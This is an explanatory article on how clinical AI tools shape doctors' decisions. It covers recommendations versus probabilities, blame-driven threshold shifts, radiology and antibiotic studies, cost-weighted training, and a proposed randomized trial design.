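When a tool outputs "treat" or "wait" instead of a probability, its designer has already chosen the threshold for treatment. Suppose a tool recommends treatment whenever the risk is above 51 percent. A doctor who treats only above 60 percent can't tell from this recommendation whether the patient's risk is 52 percent, in which case she would wait, or 90 percent. She would be better off with the probability, which she could compare with her own threshold.

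A tool's recommendation may also change how bad each error seems to a doctor. In earlier work, McLaughlin and Spiess modeled how reference points affect people's use of algorithmic advice. A recommendation can become a reference point if the doctor minds an error more when she made it against the tool's advice, perhaps because a patient or a court could blame her for it.

Take a doctor who considers a missed infection 1.3 times as bad as a needless prescription, so that she treats above 43 percent. Suppose any error she makes against the tool's advice feels twice as bad:

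- If the tool recommends treatment, a missed infection counts as 2.6 needless prescriptions, and her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2.6), or 28 percent.
- If the tool recommends waiting, a needless prescription counts double, and her threshold rises to 2/(2 + 1.3), or 61 percent.

She would now follow the tool's advice to treat a patient with a 35 percent risk, even if the tool gave her no new information. An analyst who saw only her decisions would think she had learned something from the tool. If she had stated a probability before and after the recommendation, the analyst would see that her belief had not changed.

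This might help explain a result from British hospitals. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* summarizes a randomized study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals decided whether patients in written cases could switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. Most decisions were similar with and without AI advice, and the clinicians recognized and ignored incorrect advice. But they were significantly more likely to follow its advice when the AI recommended not switching. They opened the AI's explanations in only 9 percent of the cases where one was available.

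The clinicians may have found the cautious advice more credible, or it may have made them more afraid of being blamed if a switch went wrong. The study did not aim to separate these explanations. If the clinicians believed the cautious advice more, better evidence of the tool's accuracy could even out their response, but if they feared blame, a hospital might have to assure them that it supports switching. In either case, a tool meant to shorten intravenous treatment could prolong it for some patients.

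*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system gradually introduced an FDA-approved AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism. The data cover more than 100,000 scans of real patients. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84 percent of cases when it reported an embolism and 97 percent when it reported none. They initially rejected 30 percent of its positive findings, but only 12 percent by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

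Radiologists may have rejected fewer findings because they learned that the AI was usually right, or because contradicting it came to seem riskier. Agreement alone doesn't show whether they became more accurate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patient deaths, while each radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled and reading speed stayed the same. This is encouraging, but deaths are too crude a measure to reveal small changes in the number of missed embolisms or needless treatments.

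### Building error costs into the algorithm

Developers often build payoffs into the prediction. If missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, they train the algorithm with a loss function (the score that training minimizes) that penalizes errors on pneumonia cases more heavily. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that this can make the algorithm worse, even when judged by the weighted score.

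Researchers trained neural networks on chest X-rays in two ways. In one, errors on pneumonia cases counted 99 times as much as errors on other cases. In the other, all cases counted equally during training, and the researchers applied the weight of 99 to the finished predictions. They trained each version five times and judged both by the weighted score on new X-rays, where lower is better. The average score was 0.805 for weighted training and 0.749 for weighting afterwards, a 7 percent improvement. The worst run with weighting afterwards beat the best run with weighted training.

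Weighting afterwards also improved average scores for three other chest conditions, by 1.4 to 6.2 percent, and in two tests with everyday photographs. The final yes-or-no decisions improved less, by about 6 percent for pneumonia and 2 percent for a collapsed lung, and not at all for the other two conditions. The networks follow designs from 2017 (for X-rays) and 2021 (for photographs), so the size of the effect may differ in newer systems.

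Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two things that training does. It teaches the algorithm to tell cases apart, and it teaches it which answer to give when it is unsure. The weight is right for the second task but can weaken the first. If the true chance of pneumonia is *q*, the best answer under the weighted score is

99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*).

So the algorithm should answer 50 percent when the true chance is 1 percent, 92 percent when it is 10 percent, and 99 percent when it is 50 percent. Because the last two answers are nearly the same, the algorithm gains much less from learning to distinguish a patient with a 10 percent chance from one with a 50 percent chance. This wouldn't matter if the algorithm learned perfectly, but real algorithms learn imperfectly.

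The costs still belong in the analysis, but at the point of decision rather than in training. Unweighted predictions with no adjustment for costs did worse on the weighted score than predictions from weighted training.

This is also safer when people make the final decision. A radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia when its probability is above 13 percent should send home a patient with a 1 percent chance of having it. If the algorithm's output for that patient is "50 percent" and she takes it as a probability, she will diagnose pneumonia. She would be counting the harm of a missed case twice, once in the algorithm's output and once in her own threshold.

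### A trial that separates beliefs from payoffs

To learn why decisions change, an analyst can independently randomize whether doctors see a prediction and whether they have an incentive to prescribe less. This creates four groups: neither, prediction only, incentive only, and both. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with radiologists came close, because it also assigned an accuracy bonus at random. But that bonus rewarded accurate probability estimates and did not penalize one kind of error more than the other. A trial of prescribing would need something like a small fee charged to doctors for each antibiotic they prescribe before the laboratory result.

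The table shows Doctor A's expected prescribing if the fee raises her threshold from 0.45 to 0.50. Each cell gives her prescriptions per 1,000 patients and, in brackets, the number of infected patients she treats. The last row gives the prediction a weight of 0.26, as estimated for the radiologists, and gives her own information its full weight.

| | No fee | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 390 (240) | 315 (204) |
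| Prediction, used perfectly | 403 (273) | 350 (248) |
| Prediction, given too little weight | 389 (254) | 319 (220) |

If she used the prediction perfectly, she would write 13 more prescriptions without the fee and 35 more with it. If she gave it too little weight, her total would hardly change in either case. An analyst with only the totals might conclude that she had ignored the prediction, but the laboratory results would show that she was treating about 15 more infected patients.

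The doctors should state the probability of infection before they see the prediction and again afterwards, then decide. A prediction should change the second probability but not the threshold for prescribing. If doctors who see predictions start to prescribe at a different stated probability, the tool has changed their payoffs as well as their beliefs. The fee should change the threshold and leave the stated probabilities alone. If it changes those probabilities, doctors may be examining patients more carefully, or they may be adjusting their answers to justify their decisions. To discourage such adjustments, the trial could pay doctors in all four groups for accurate probabilities.

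The first probability would also help settle the disagreement between the 2020 and 2023 versions of the antibiotic study. If doctors assume even odds of infection before examining a patient, as in the 2020 model, their probabilities will be too high on average. If they know how common infections are in their clinics, their probabilities should average close to the actual rate of 38 percent.

It makes sense to assign the fee by clinic, because a doctor is unlikely to switch priorities from one patient to the next. The trial can assign predictions by patient, but a doctor who sees many of them may learn how common infections are and start treating her other patients differently, so some clinics should get no predictions. Being asked for a probability may also make a doctor think harder, so the trial should skip the question in a random share of consultations and check whether decisions differ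 there. Another group could see a recommendation from the same algorithm instead of the probability, to test whether the wording changes the threshold.

The trial would have to be large if it measured only total prescribing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 3.5 percent increase that Ribers and Ullrich forecast, it would need about 20,000 consultations with the prediction and 20,000 without, even before accounting for similarities between patients in the same clinic. That is slightly more than their whole two-year sample. Because every patient has a laboratory result, the trial could instead measure prescribing to infected patients, for whom the forecast change is larger. Detecting the forecast 8.3 percent increase in treated infections would take about 3,600 consultations with the prediction and 3,600 without.
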